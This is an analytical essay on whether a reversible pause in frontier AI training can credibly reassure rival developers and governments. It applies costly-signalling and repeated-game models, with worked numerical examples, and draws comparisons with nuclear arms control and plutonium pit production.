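# Can a Pause That Is Easy to Undo Reassure Rivals? The Credibility of Reversible AI Restraint

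## What a pause on AI development is meant to tell a rival

A pause on AI development is a halt to training AI systems above a stated level of capability, during which the developer keeps its computer chips and staff. Most people who propose one want time for safety research or for laws and institutions to catch up. But a government or company that pauses usually also hopes its competitors will conclude that it does not intend to race ahead and that they can safely slow down too. Whether they have good reason to conclude this is a hard question, mostly because a pause is so easy to undo.

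By comparison, the United States has been slow to restart regular production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. During the Cold War it made them in quantity at the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado. The plant closed in 1989 after a federal raid over environmental offences, not as an act of disarmament, and the country has not made pits regularly since. According to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, Los Alamos National Laboratory produced 31 between 2007 and 2011. In 2018 the government adopted a plan to make 80 a year. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, identified at least $18 billion to $24 billion in potential costs for that capacity. Liang (2026), in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, reported that the larger of the two planned sites should be complete in September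 2035. That would be seventeen years after the plan was adopted, even though the country already knew how to make pits.

Stopping an AI training run destroys nothing comparable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes training a single model on about 100,000 chips at Meta, where something breaks roughly every 18 minutes. Under the standard method, every chip then stops and the job restarts from the last saved copy of the model, which takes up to ten minutes. The paper's method cuts the delay to three minutes. In these restarts, the staff are on hand and the software is unchanged. A developer that had paused for six months would need longer, since it would probably have put the chips to other work and would want to revise its plans, but it would not have to build anything.

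### What stops and what stays

Developers train an AI model by feeding a program enormous quantities of text, images and other data. The program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. For a leading model this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Running the finished model to answer questions or write code is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides a laboratory's compute among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. The same chips can do any of these jobs. A pause stops the capability research, but customers can still use their chatbots, and safety researchers may get more compute than they had before.

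A developer that pauses keeps its chips, the staff who know how to use them, their methods, and its saved models, including any half-trained ones. It loses the progress it would have made during the pause and the sales that a better model would have brought.

A developer can recover even some of the lost time, because companies can keep building data centres during a pause unless somebody forbids it. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a developer that paused for a year would return with four times the compute. Methods improve too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an internationally verified halt that would restrict some research as well as large training runs, because better algorithms can make AI systems more capable even while large runs are banned. A pause that covers only large runs may let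 the developer move faster afterwards than it did before.

### Talk, cost and reassurance

Economists and international relations scholars have terms for this kind of problem, which a simple example can introduce. Suppose two bakers on one street, Anna and Ben, both open on Sundays because each fears losing customers to the other. Anna, the sender, tells Ben, the receiver, that she would like to stop. Ben cannot see Anna's type. She may be sincere and want both of them to have Sundays off, or she may be an opportunist who hopes Ben will let his Sunday staff go so that she can reopen and take his customers.

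Anna's announcement is cheap talk, because an opportunist could say the same words at the same price. If she instead rents her shop to a church every Sunday for a year, she sends a costly signal: the lease rules out the Sunday trade that an opportunist was after, so an opportunist would be much less willing to sign it. In either case she is attempting reassurance, which means persuading a rival that she will not exploit him. (Much of the older theory deals with the opposite task, persuading a rival that one will fight.)

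Now suppose Anna locks her door on Sundays but keeps her ovens, flour and staff in place. She loses the day's takings, but an opportunist might gladly give up three Sundays' takings to get Ben to dismiss his staff. The loss helps Ben judge whether Anna is sincere only if it would hurt an opportunist more than a sincere baker. A paused AI developer is in much the same position as Anna.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI. It defines costly signals as "statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price" if it backs down, and includes both costs sunk at the outset and promises that carry a penalty if broken. A pause alone is a weak signal by that definition, because a developer that ends one gets its research programme back and any penalty is to its reputation.

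### What the receiver wants to know

A rival watching the other side pause wants to know whether it has really stopped, whether it intends to stay stopped, and how much warning there would be if it started again. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage sets similar conditions for regarding a developer as harmless. Outsiders must be confident that the developer's statements about how it uses its technology are complete and accurate, that it has no current plan to harm others, and that if this changed, there would be visible signs early enough for others to act.

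Whether training has stopped is a question of fact, but it is hard to settle from outside. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, concedes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that their inputs are general-purpose. Gan's three uses of compute illustrate the difficulty, since a data centre full of busy chips may be serving customers, as the pause allows, or training a forbidden model.

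Intentions are even harder to verify, because there is nothing to inspect. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a related promise that the United States, if it gained overwhelming AI capabilities, would not use them to threaten the survival of other countries. That promise concerns the use of AI rather than a halt in training, but two of the difficulties they describe also apply to a pause. An aggressive government could feign restraint while it bides its time, and a sincere government's intentions can change. Formal models of signalling generally assume that the sender's type is fixed, but officials leave office and those who stay change their minds, so a government that is sincere when it begins a pause may not be committed to it months later.

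Patell and Guest also give reasons to think that reassuring a rival is easier than it looks. A rival is rarely certain of the worst, so raising its confidence somewhat may be enough. The reassurance only has to last until the strategic situation has changed.

Gan calls the time a country has left to act on a rival's secret advance the response window. In Gan's worked example, a country that is six months behind and cheats at the start of a joint pause needs 12 months to reach the capability at which the leader stopped. If it waits until month 24 to cheat, it needs 5.74 months, because it has been accumulating chips. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real country. It is more certain that waiting shortens the time needed, since this requires only that compute keeps growing while the leader stands still.

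A good answer to one of these questions can make up for a poor answer to another. When a country has destroyed its warheads and the plants that make them, its rivals can tolerate some doubt about its intentions, because it would need years to rearm if it changed its mind. A paused AI developer could resume with far less warning, so its rivals have to rely much more on their judgement of its intentions, which are the hardest thing for them to see.

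### Pausing alone, on condition, or by agreement

In a unilateral pause, one side stops regardless of what the others do. In a conditional pause, one side says it will stop if the others do too. In an agreed pause, the parties stop on terms they have negotiated, usually with some way to check compliance.

Public debate tends to treat these as the same. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, has a supporter who wants a transparent, mutually enforceable agreement with China and an opponent who keeps answering that America cannot pause alone. The supporter says that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause" and quotes real campaigners. The activist group PauseAI asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the goal is not for one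 country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at a round of protests for a pause, describes a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and an international pause follows. The dialogue is one-sided and does not survey opinion, but the quotations are clear enough about what these campaigners ask for.

They have reasons for not asking for more. According to Anthropic's essay, one company could pause immediately, but this would be of limited use because it would mainly change who is in front. In Gan's model, a leader that halts with a six-month lead still loses it, though the follower takes 12 months to catch up. The follower at first draws 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and that source runs out as the gap closes.

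Anthropic offers a conditional pause instead. It expects that it would slow down or stop if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* noted that this falls short of a unilateral pledge and that it came less than a week after the company had filed confidentially to go public. For now, the statement is close to cheap talk. The systems for checking compliance do not exist, so the condition cannot be met and Anthropic can keep training without breaking its word. The statement does give rivals explicit terms on which they could test the company.

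An agreed pause needs many more provisions. Anthropic wants the agreement to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reprints questions from the policy writer Dean Ball, including what happens if the two parties disagree about whether the conditions for resuming have been met, and whether governments would have to stop researchers and capital from moving to third countries.

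The terms for leaving a pause matter as much as the terms for joining it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a party give four months' notice before withdrawing. The reasoning is that if a country that has not signed begins to build a data centre for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, the signatories need time to stay ahead of it, and the fastest such construction so far took about four months. This works for a newcomer that has to build a data centre, but a signatory that has kept its chips has nothing to construct. The notice period therefore protects the other signatories only if the departing party honours it or if they can detect a breach.

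Companies face a legal obstacle that governments do not. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law targets agreements among competitors to restrict output, and that a formal pause closely resembles one. A company that pauses on its own is fairly safe because it has made no agreement. But to prove an unlawful agreement, a plaintiff would use the same commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for defection that would make a pause believable to a competitor.

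### Rival states and rival companies

How a receiver interprets a pause depends on who the receiver is. A competing company sees its rival's products, prices and job advertisements, and it hires the rival's former staff. A foreign government gets less of this information, but it has satellites and intelligence services, and it can demand inspections as part of a treaty.

The stakes for companies and states differ even more. A company that wrongly trusts a competitor's pause loses customers, investors and perhaps its place at the frontier. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called on all laboratories to pause certain training runs for six months. Felstead thinks it drew tens of thousands of signatures but no pauses because laboratories feared these losses and none could be confident that the others would follow. The worst case for a state is worse. Patell and Guest consider governments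 that come to believe a rival's AI could threaten their country's survival, and that might risk war to prevent it.

The contest between the leading states is also close. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, while Finke uses an estimate of about seven months. With a gap this small, a real American pause would give China a chance to take the lead, and Chinese officials would have to judge how long that chance would last.

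CSET warns that companies and governments may understand costs differently, so they can disagree about how large a sacrifice the same pause is. Several months of forgone revenue would impress a competitor that answers to its own investors, but a defence ministry might find it small compared with the power it thinks advanced AI could bring.

A company also cannot easily choose which of these receivers it is addressing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go-playing program, by treating the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. If officials in Beijing still think that way, they may take one laboratory's pause for a US government decision, and may hold Washington responsible when the laboratory resumes training.

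## Signalling models and the cost of a pause

A rival cannot see whether a developer that pauses is sincere, but it can learn a good deal from the pause if most opportunists would have kept training. It learns nothing if an opportunist would have paused as well. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, the political scientist Kai Quek (2020) traces economic models based on this reasoning to Michael Spence, who in 1973 treated education as a signal to employers. Spence assumed that a degree did not make workers more productive, but employers could still learn from it because better workers found it easier to obtain.

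### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) applied the idea to disputes between states. Its model has a defender, which wants to protect something such as an ally's territory, and a challenger, which might try to take it. Only the defender knows whether it would fight. The defender sends a signal, and the challenger then decides whether to go ahead. If it does, the defender either fights or gives way.

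Fearon considers two ways a defender can make its signal costly. It can sink costs, which means spending money at the outset that it cannot recover whatever happens next. It can also tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it gives way, with no initial expense. Leaders usually tie their hands by making a public threat, so that voters will punish them if they don't carry it out. Political scientists call such penalties audience costs.

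An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff by sending a costly signal and then giving way when challenged. They also do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands makes war more likely. A leader who has made retreat harmful to himself may end up fighting over something he would otherwise have given up.

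In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Branislav Slantchev (2005) points out that a state that mobilises its army pays for doing so whatever happens, and also becomes more likely to win a war, which makes backing down less attractive. When Slantchev put both effects into one model, bluffing became possible. So even in a military crisis, a costly act does not prove that a leader will fight.

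Fearon's results are about signalling resolve, and they do not carry over directly to a pause, which is an attempt at reassurance. In a crisis, the state that cares most about an ally will usually also spend the most to protect it, so heavy spending is a sign of resolve. But a large sacrifice made to reassure a rival may not be a sign of good intentions. An opportunist may be willing to give up the most for the rival's trust, because it has the most to gain from abusing it.

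### Kydd's model of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a model of reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in a 2005 book. His central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out Kydd's game with numbers. Two players meet twice, and each time they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate. For AI developers, cooperating would mean holding back and not cooperating would mean racing. A sincere player likes mutual restraint best, but an opportunist would rather race while the other holds back.

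| What happens | Value to a sincere player | Value to an opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It races while the other holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back while the other races | −1 | −1 |

Neither player knows the other's type. After the first round each sees what the other did, revises its belief and plays again. The first-round values are those in the table multiplied by α, which measures how much the first round matters compared with the second.

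An opportunist always races in the second round because no later round follows. A sincere player holds back only if it is confident enough that the other player is sincere too. If it puts that probability at t, its expected payoff is 2t − (1 − t) from holding back and t from racing. These are equal at t = 0.5, so it must be at least 50% confident to hold back. The threshold rises with the damage from being exploited. If a player that held back alone lost 1.5 instead of 1, a sincere player would need to be at least 60% confident.

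Now suppose each side starts out 40% confident that the other is sincere, which is too low for cooperation in the second round unless something changes. Suppose also that sincere players hold back in the first round and afterwards trust anyone who did the same. An opportunist has to choose between exploiting its rival immediately and pretending to be sincere in order to exploit that rival later.

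If the first round matters half as much as the second (α = 0.5), racing immediately is worth 0.4 to the opportunist on average. Holding back loses it 0.1 in the first round but gains it 0.8 in the second, for a total of 0.7, so it pretends to be sincere. If the rounds matter equally (α = 1), racing immediately is worth 0.8 and pretending only 0.6, so the opportunist races. A sincere player with the same stakes expects 1.0 from holding back and 0.4 from racing, so it holds back, and its rival can tell that it is sincere. But if the first round matters five times as much as the second (α = 5), a sincere player expects 1.8 from holding back and 2.0 from racing, so it races too.

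The gesture therefore has to impose a burden that a sincere player will accept and an opportunist will not. Game theorists call this outcome a separating equilibrium, because the two types behave differently. With these values and a starting belief t below 50%, it exists when α lies between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). That range is 0.8 to 4 at a starting belief of 40%, and 0.2 to 0.25 at 10%. Below the range, opportunists imitate sincere players some of the time, so seeing a player hold back gives a rival only weak evidence of sincerity.

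The range narrows as trust falls, but it never disappears. Both types lose the same amount if a rival exploits them, but only the opportunist gives up a chance to exploit the rival, so a sincere player is always somewhat more willing to hold back. Kydd concludes that two states which really want only security can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first. He was answering offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about one another and object that a gesture safe enough for a nervous, well-meaning state will also be easy enough for a hostile one to fake. *Overcoming Mistrust*, also from 2000, extends the argument to larger groups, which can build trust from small initial gestures too. Kydd's best-known historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawal of Soviet forces from Europe. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory, players cooperated less often than the theory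 predicts.

Kydd's result is encouraging for advocates of a pause, with two reservations. First, his small gestures are small only relative to what comes later. Even at 10% trust, the first step has to put at stake about a fifth as much as the second round does. If the second round decides who leads in a technology that could change the military balance, a pause of a few weeks probably falls well short of that fifth. The model guarantees that some suitable gesture exists, but a short pause may not be large enough. Second, an opportunistic receiver will not reciprocate however clearly the sender demonstrates its sincerity, because it would rather race against a rival that has stopped.

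### Four kinds of cost

Quek noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Two yes-or-no properties give four combinations, and earlier writers had named only two. Quek calls the other two installment costs and reducible costs.

Installment costs fall due over time. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. The cost of building it is sunk, but the United States also has to guard the weapons, maintain them and pay specialists for as long as the base exists. Quek puts the specialised storage at $384 million in total and the upkeep of a single NATO nuclear base at about $260 million a year, so the installments soon exceed the initial cost.

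Reducible costs work more like a deposit. The sender pays at the outset and recovers some or all of the money if it does what it said. A government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis pays for them immediately, but it will lose fewer people if war comes, which makes its threat to fight easier to believe. A signal meant to reassure must instead let the sender recover its money by holding back.

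CSET applied all four headings to AI. Its examples of tying hands include unilateral policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies and public promises to test models. It lists licensing requirements and testing facilities as sunk costs, and long-running verification and tools for tracking chip use in data centres as installment costs. For reducible costs, it suggests investing in interpretable models, an expense that a developer might later recoup. These categories overlap, since a licensing regime, for instance, also costs money every year it runs. Most of the examples are also ways to show that one is developing AI responsibly, not that one has stopped developing it.

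CSET's closest case to a pause is Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. CSET treats the revenue Anthropic gave up by waiting as an installment cost, and argues that this made the company's safety commitments more credible. But delaying a release does not stop a company from training its next model, so an opportunist that mainly wanted to lead in capability would have lost some revenue but could still have pursued that lead.

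A pause on training contains all four kinds of cost, in very unequal amounts.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does payment depend on its later conduct? | What this means for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | At the outset | No | Work lost when training stops, which is little if the developer saves its half-trained models |
| Installment costs | Over time | No, in the pure case | Progress and sales forgone in each month of the pause |
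| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays if it breaks its word | Damage to reputation from resuming early, plus any penalty the sender has accepted |
| Reducible costs | At the outset | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A deposit that comes back if the pause holds |

Most of the cost of a reversible pause comes in installments, and Quek identifies a weakness in them. In the pure case, the sender cannot escape future payments, as when a state finds that dismantling a base costs more than keeping it. In other cases the sender can stop paying, and the receiver has to allow for that possibility when the commitment begins. Quek observes that tying hands solves commitment problems, whereas installments the sender can stop create them and may need to be supported by tied hands.

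A developer can end a reversible pause, and the sacrifice it involves, whenever it likes. A rival should not credit the developer with 12 months of sacrifice for announcing a 12-month pause, because after the first day the developer has given up only one day.

A developer that uses the chips freed by a pause to serve customers earns money that offsets part of its loss. It can then stay paused for longer, which makes its promise more believable. But an opportunist can do the same, so the pause becomes less useful for telling the types apart. CSET also warns that a sender may send several signals at once and that these may conflict. For example, a rival that sees a paused developer ordering many new chips has reason to wonder what they are for.

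### How far a pause should change a rival's mind

Suppose the rival receiving the signal initially sees a 40% chance that the sender is sincere, and will reciprocate if its estimate reaches 60%. This is like facing one sender drawn at random from 100, of whom 40 are sincere and 60 are opportunists.

If all 100 senders would pause, seeing a pause leaves the receiver's belief that the sender is sincere at 40%, because 40 of the 100 are sincere. If no opportunist would pause, only the 40 sincere senders pause and the belief rises to 100%. If half of the 60 opportunists would pause, 70 senders pause in total and the belief is 40 out of 70, or 57%, just short of what the receiver needs.

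More generally, if sincere senders always pause and an opportunist pauses with probability q, the belief after a pause is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q).

This reaches 60% only when q is at most about 0.44, so the receiver only needs to believe that more than half of opportunists would refuse to pause. A pause will not meet even this modest requirement if opportunists give up almost nothing by pausing.

The limit depends on how much the receiver trusts the sender before the pause. If that trust starts at 50%, up to two-thirds of opportunists could pause and the receiver would still reciprocate. If it starts at 20%, no more than a sixth of them could. A pause that reassures a fairly trusting competitor might therefore not reassure a suspicious government.

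Sincere senders may not always pause, because they too can fear falling behind. If only half of them would pause, the limit for opportunists also halves, to about 22%. How much a pause reassures rivals depends on how much more often sincere senders pause than opportunists do, so evidence that opportunists rarely pause is of little use if sincere senders rarely pause either.

So far the sender's type has been fixed, but governments change. Patell and Guest model this as a chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive after it has sent its signal. If a sincere sender in the example here has a 20% chance of becoming an opportunist, and opportunists never reform, the receiver must be 75% confident that the sender is sincere now to be 60% confident that it will be sincere later. The limit on q again falls to about 22%. If the chance of a change exceeded 40%, even proof that the sender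 is sincere now would not be enough.

The stakes also matter. In Patell and Guest's model, the receiver can start a preventive war to stop the other side from gaining overwhelming power. It will do so if the chance of the other side gaining that power exceeds the harm the receiver would suffer from war divided by the harm it would suffer from domination. A state that thought domination ten times as bad as war would fight if the chance were above 10%.

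### Why an opportunist may pay more

Patell and Guest show why a sender cannot always make itself believed by spending more. In their model, State A is about to acquire AI powerful enough to dominate State B, and State B can attack first. State A may be restrained, in which case it gains nothing from domination, or aggressive.

Suppose that State A would lose 10 from a war and, if aggressive, would gain 20 from domination. A restrained state would spend up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would spend up to 30, because State B's trust would also give it the chance to dominate. Both would make a payment of 5, so that payment would not help State B distinguish them. A payment of 15 would be worse, because only an aggressive state would make it. An aggressive state would make any payment that a restrained state would, so no payment can signal restraint.

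This is why Patell and Guest find sunk costs poorly suited to showing restraint. Installment costs have the same defect if State A incurs them whatever it does. In Fearon's crises, by contrast, a resolved state usually has more to gain from being believed.

For a pause to separate sincere developers from opportunists, it must hurt opportunists enough more to outweigh their larger gain from being trusted. Suppose a rival's trust is worth 10 to a sincere developer and 30 to an opportunist, and each month of pausing loses the sincere developer 1 and the opportunist 4. A sincere developer would accept an eight-month pause, losing 8 to gain 10, but an opportunist would refuse because it would lose 32 to gain 30. If the opportunist lost only 2 a month, the pause would have to last more than 15 months to deter it, and a sincere developer would not pause for more than 10. Because trust is worth three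 times as much to the opportunist, each month of pausing must hurt it more than three times as much.

A pause would probably hurt an opportunist more than a sincere developer. The opportunist cares most about being ahead, and a month without progress sets it back. The sincere developer also loses sales, but it may think that racing is dangerous for everyone, itself included, and may use the time for safety research. These benefits offset some of its losses. Finding out whether the difference is large enough requires empirical evidence from outside the models.

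Giving up capability is a better test of a developer's sincerity than giving up revenue. A lost dollar is worth the same to either type of developer, and an opportunist may regard it as a cheap investment in being trusted. Capability is the better test only if the developer really does give it up. An opportunist that kept training in secret would avoid that loss and still look restrained.

Tying hands can also reassure the receiver, without the receiver having to learn the sender's type. In the same example, even an aggressive State A would keep its word if it would lose more by breaking it than the 20 it could gain from domination. State B would still be only 40% sure that State A was sincere, but it could expect good behaviour from either type. The 60% threshold therefore applies to confidence in the sender's conduct, which the sender can raise through penalties as well as through evidence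 of its character. A bare pause does little to raise that confidence, because the sender has arranged hardly any penalty for resuming.

Patell and Guest also discuss what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that make the feared action very difficult or impossible. A rival that was sure such a step had worked would not need to judge the other side's intentions. A pause that keeps the chips, staff and methods in place offers no such guarantee.

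### Easy to end and costly to keep

A pause has two costs for a developer: what it suffers by starting again and what it gives up while stopped. Reversibility keeps the first cost low but does not necessarily affect the second. Critics of reversible restraint sometimes conflate the two, arguing as though anything easy to undo must also cost little to keep up.

A developer that pauses training for six months may be able to restart within days or weeks, but it cannot recover the six months its rivals had to work. Adding chips during the pause only partly makes up for this, because a rival that kept training could have added just as many while also gaining six months of research and sales.

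A long pause can therefore be costly even though it is easy to end. Its value as a signal also grows with time, because each month the developer makes more of the sacrifice it promised. In the earlier example, the receiver starts with a 40% belief that the sender is sincere. If every sender pauses at first, sincere senders stay paused, and a tenth of the remaining opportunists resume each month, then after eight months only 43% of the opportunists are still paused. The receiver's belief that a paused sender is sincere has by then passed 60%. If only a twentieth resumed each month, this would take 16 months.

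This calculation somewhat overstates the pause's credibility, because it assumes that opportunists drop out at a steady rate. An opportunist that expected its rival to reciprocate in the eighth month would have a strong reason to stay paused through the seventh. A sender that stays paused should therefore reassure the receiver most when resuming would have been especially profitable, such as just after a competitor's breakthrough.

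In several situations, however, an opportunist loses very little by keeping a pause. The most obvious is when the pause is brief. An opportunist would give up a few weeks of training to get a rival to cancel its next data centre.

A sender with a safe lead is in a similar position. In Gan's example, the leader is six months ahead and the follower needs 12 months to close the gap, so an opportunist in the lead could pause for three months, lose some of its margin and still be ahead when it resumed. The same pause would be much riskier for a developer whose competitor was only weeks behind. A rival judging a pause therefore needs to know how close the race is as well as how long the pause has lasted.

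A developer can sometimes pause while giving up very little, depending on the timing. Patell and Guest point out that the signalling value of spending on a technical problem may depend on how much a developer would have spent anyway, and the same is true of time given up in a pause. A developer that has just finished a large training run and is waiting for new chips loses little by announcing that it will train nothing for two months, as does one that has run short of money. The rival should compare the pause with what the developer would otherwise have been doing, which an outsider may find hard to establish.

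The scope of the pause also matters. If it covers only large training runs, an opportunist can keep improving its methods and lose only the time it would have spent applying them at full scale.

A pause that is long, broad and made in a close race can thus be a meaningful signal despite being reversible, but it cannot guarantee the sender's future behaviour. The months already lost are evidence that the sender was willing to hold back under the conditions at the time, but they add no penalty for resuming tomorrow. Even a sincere sender may have stronger reasons to resume in the tenth month than in the first if it comes to care more about its position as its rivals draw level.

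### Promises about powerful AI

Patell and Guest's findings concern American promises about the use of powerful AI, so they apply to a pause only by analogy. The difficulties they describe still help to show where a pause is easier or harder to believe.

The main difficulty is that a country with overwhelming military superiority might care much less about its reputation than a country that has to deal with others again. Domestic penalties also look doubtful, since American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Patell and Guest think these audience costs would still exist but would probably be too small to make the promise credible by themselves.

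They see more potential in reducible costs. For example, the United States could house a large number of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The arrangement would not depend on voters or reputation. But no state has done anything quite like this, and an amount that seems large today might look trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. An aggressive government might also try to take the chips back by force.

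Patell and Guest's conclusion depends on what the adversary already believes. If the adversary is confident both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use that advantage aggressively, they think a credible promise is very hard to make and might take several measures at once, together with technical breakthroughs. If the adversary doubts either point, which they think is more realistic, restraint becomes more feasible.

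Promising to pause is in one respect easier than promising not to use AI to overwhelm another country, because a developer that has stopped training does not yet have the power its rivals fear. If it resumes, they may still have time to restart their own programmes, impose sanctions or refuse to cooperate on other matters. Breaking the pause would immediately gain it only a head start of some months, far less than world domination, so ordinary penalties could still outweigh the gain. But a pause is also harder to believe, because a developer might resume training without being noticed, whereas a country that used AI to overwhelm another would presumably be noticed, at least by its victim.

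How much these differences help depends on what people expect a head start to lead to. Patell and Guest mention that a small lead in AI could compound into a very large one, with each system helping to build the next. A government that expects this will see a broken pause as the first step towards the kind of domination they model, and will want strong evidence before it stops its own work. If it expects to catch up within a year, it can take more risk.

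## Models of repeated interaction and the value of being able to resume

In the signalling models, a pause that is easy to end is less credible, because a sender that faces no penalty for resuming gives its rival little reason to rely on its promise. But those models leave out most of what the rival could do if the sender broke that promise. If both sides have paused and both can restart quickly, a side that cheats gains only a short head start before its competitor resumes, and it loses the benefits of mutual restraint. The chips and staff that let one side resume quickly can therefore also discourage the other from cheating.

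### A game played many times

Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can react to what happened before. Suppose two AI developers decide in each period whether to hold back or advance. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

If two rivals play only once, each does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. If they keep playing, each can hold back until the other advances, and then race for good.

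Whether this rule deters cheating depends on how much the developers care about the future. Let δ be the weight they give to the next period relative to the current one, so that a payoff two periods away is multiplied by δ². A developer that always holds back gets 3 in every period, worth 3/(1 − δ). If its rival responds one period after the cheating starts, a cheater gets 5 once and 1 in every later period, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good as cheating when δ is 0.5 or more.

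If the rival needs two periods to notice and respond, the cheater collects 5 twice. Holding back is then at least as good as cheating only if δ² is at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.71. If the response takes n periods, δⁿ must be at least 0.5, which requires a δ of about 0.89 or more for six periods and 0.94 or more for twelve.

If the cheated side can never resume, the cheater gets 5 every round instead of the 3 it would get by holding back. Restraint therefore cannot last, however patient the two sides are.

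With these payoffs, a potential cheater has to care at least half as much about the time when the response arrives as it does about today. Ordinary impatience is a small obstacle, because a government that gave each year 10% less weight than the one before would still give payoffs six years away more than half the weight of today's. But δ also has to reflect the chance that the contest ends before the response arrives, for example because a third country takes the lead. If there is a 10% chance each month that the contest ends, the response has to arrive within six months.

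A temporary punishment can deter cheating. Compared with mutual restraint, a developer that cheats for one period gains 2, then loses 2 in each period of racing that follows. If the response comes after one period, two periods of racing are enough to deter cheating when δ is at least 0.62, and three are enough when it is at least 0.54. The developers can then return to restraint. This matters if monitoring sometimes produces false alarms, because under a rule of racing forever, a single false alarm would start a permanent race.

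The threat of punishment makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to advance, holding back earns 0, so both race and neither has a reason to change. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, describes a similar situation among companies. If they all trusted the same outside risk assessments, they could compete less intensely step by step, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The group calls this "very fragile" because any leading company could defect and restart the race.

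### Spare capacity as a threat

Economists have studied similar threats between firms. In Avinash Dixit's 1980 model, an established firm builds its factory before a potential competitor decides whether to enter the market. Since the firm has already paid for the capacity, it can raise output cheaply, so the competitor may expect prices too low to make entry worthwhile. Dixit found that the firm would not build capacity that it would leave idle after a competitor entered, because the competitor would see that the threat was empty. Similarly, a paused developer's chips deter cheating only if rivals believe the developer would use them to resume training.

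In William Brock and José Scheinkman's 1985 model, firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. They can punish a price-cutter by flooding the market, but only as far as their capacity allows. More capacity makes the punishment harsher, but it also lets a firm that undercuts the others win more customers. Adding firms of a given size can therefore make collusion easier up to a point and then harder. Compute has the same double effect during a pause, since a developer could use the same chips to respond to a rival's breach or to break the pause itself.

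Nuclear strategists reached similar ideas much earlier. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces them to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan to put nuclear energy under an international authority. Its drafters accepted that the authority could not defend its plants against their host countries, and proposed spreading the plants among the major powers. If one country seized those on its territory, the others could seize theirs and keep up. In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn suggested that being able to mobilise could be especially valuable under arms control, and he later argued that it would help to make violations unprofitable. In 1984 Jonathan Schell, a disarmament campaigner, proposed abolishing nuclear weapons while keeping the ability to rebuild them, so that "factory would deter factory".

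Ford also notes that a country would have to keep staff trained for work they were not doing, and that the programme could decay over the years. An AI developer would have less trouble with this, because its engineers would still be running large data centres for customers and could do safety research on existing models.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of deterrence, was much less optimistic. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he agreed that disarmed states could deter one another by making it known that they would promptly match any rearmament. But in a serious crisis, each government would have to assume that the others had started rebuilding. Whoever finished a few weapons first could attack the other side's laboratories, or threaten to attack them unless work stopped. Schelling therefore expected "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and a strong temptation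 to strike first.

In the repeated game, a developer that responds late to cheating has lost some ground but can still race, whereas in Schelling's account a country that responds late may have no laboratories left. If so, its position matches the case in the game where the cheated side never resumes, and restraint cannot be sustained however patient the players are.

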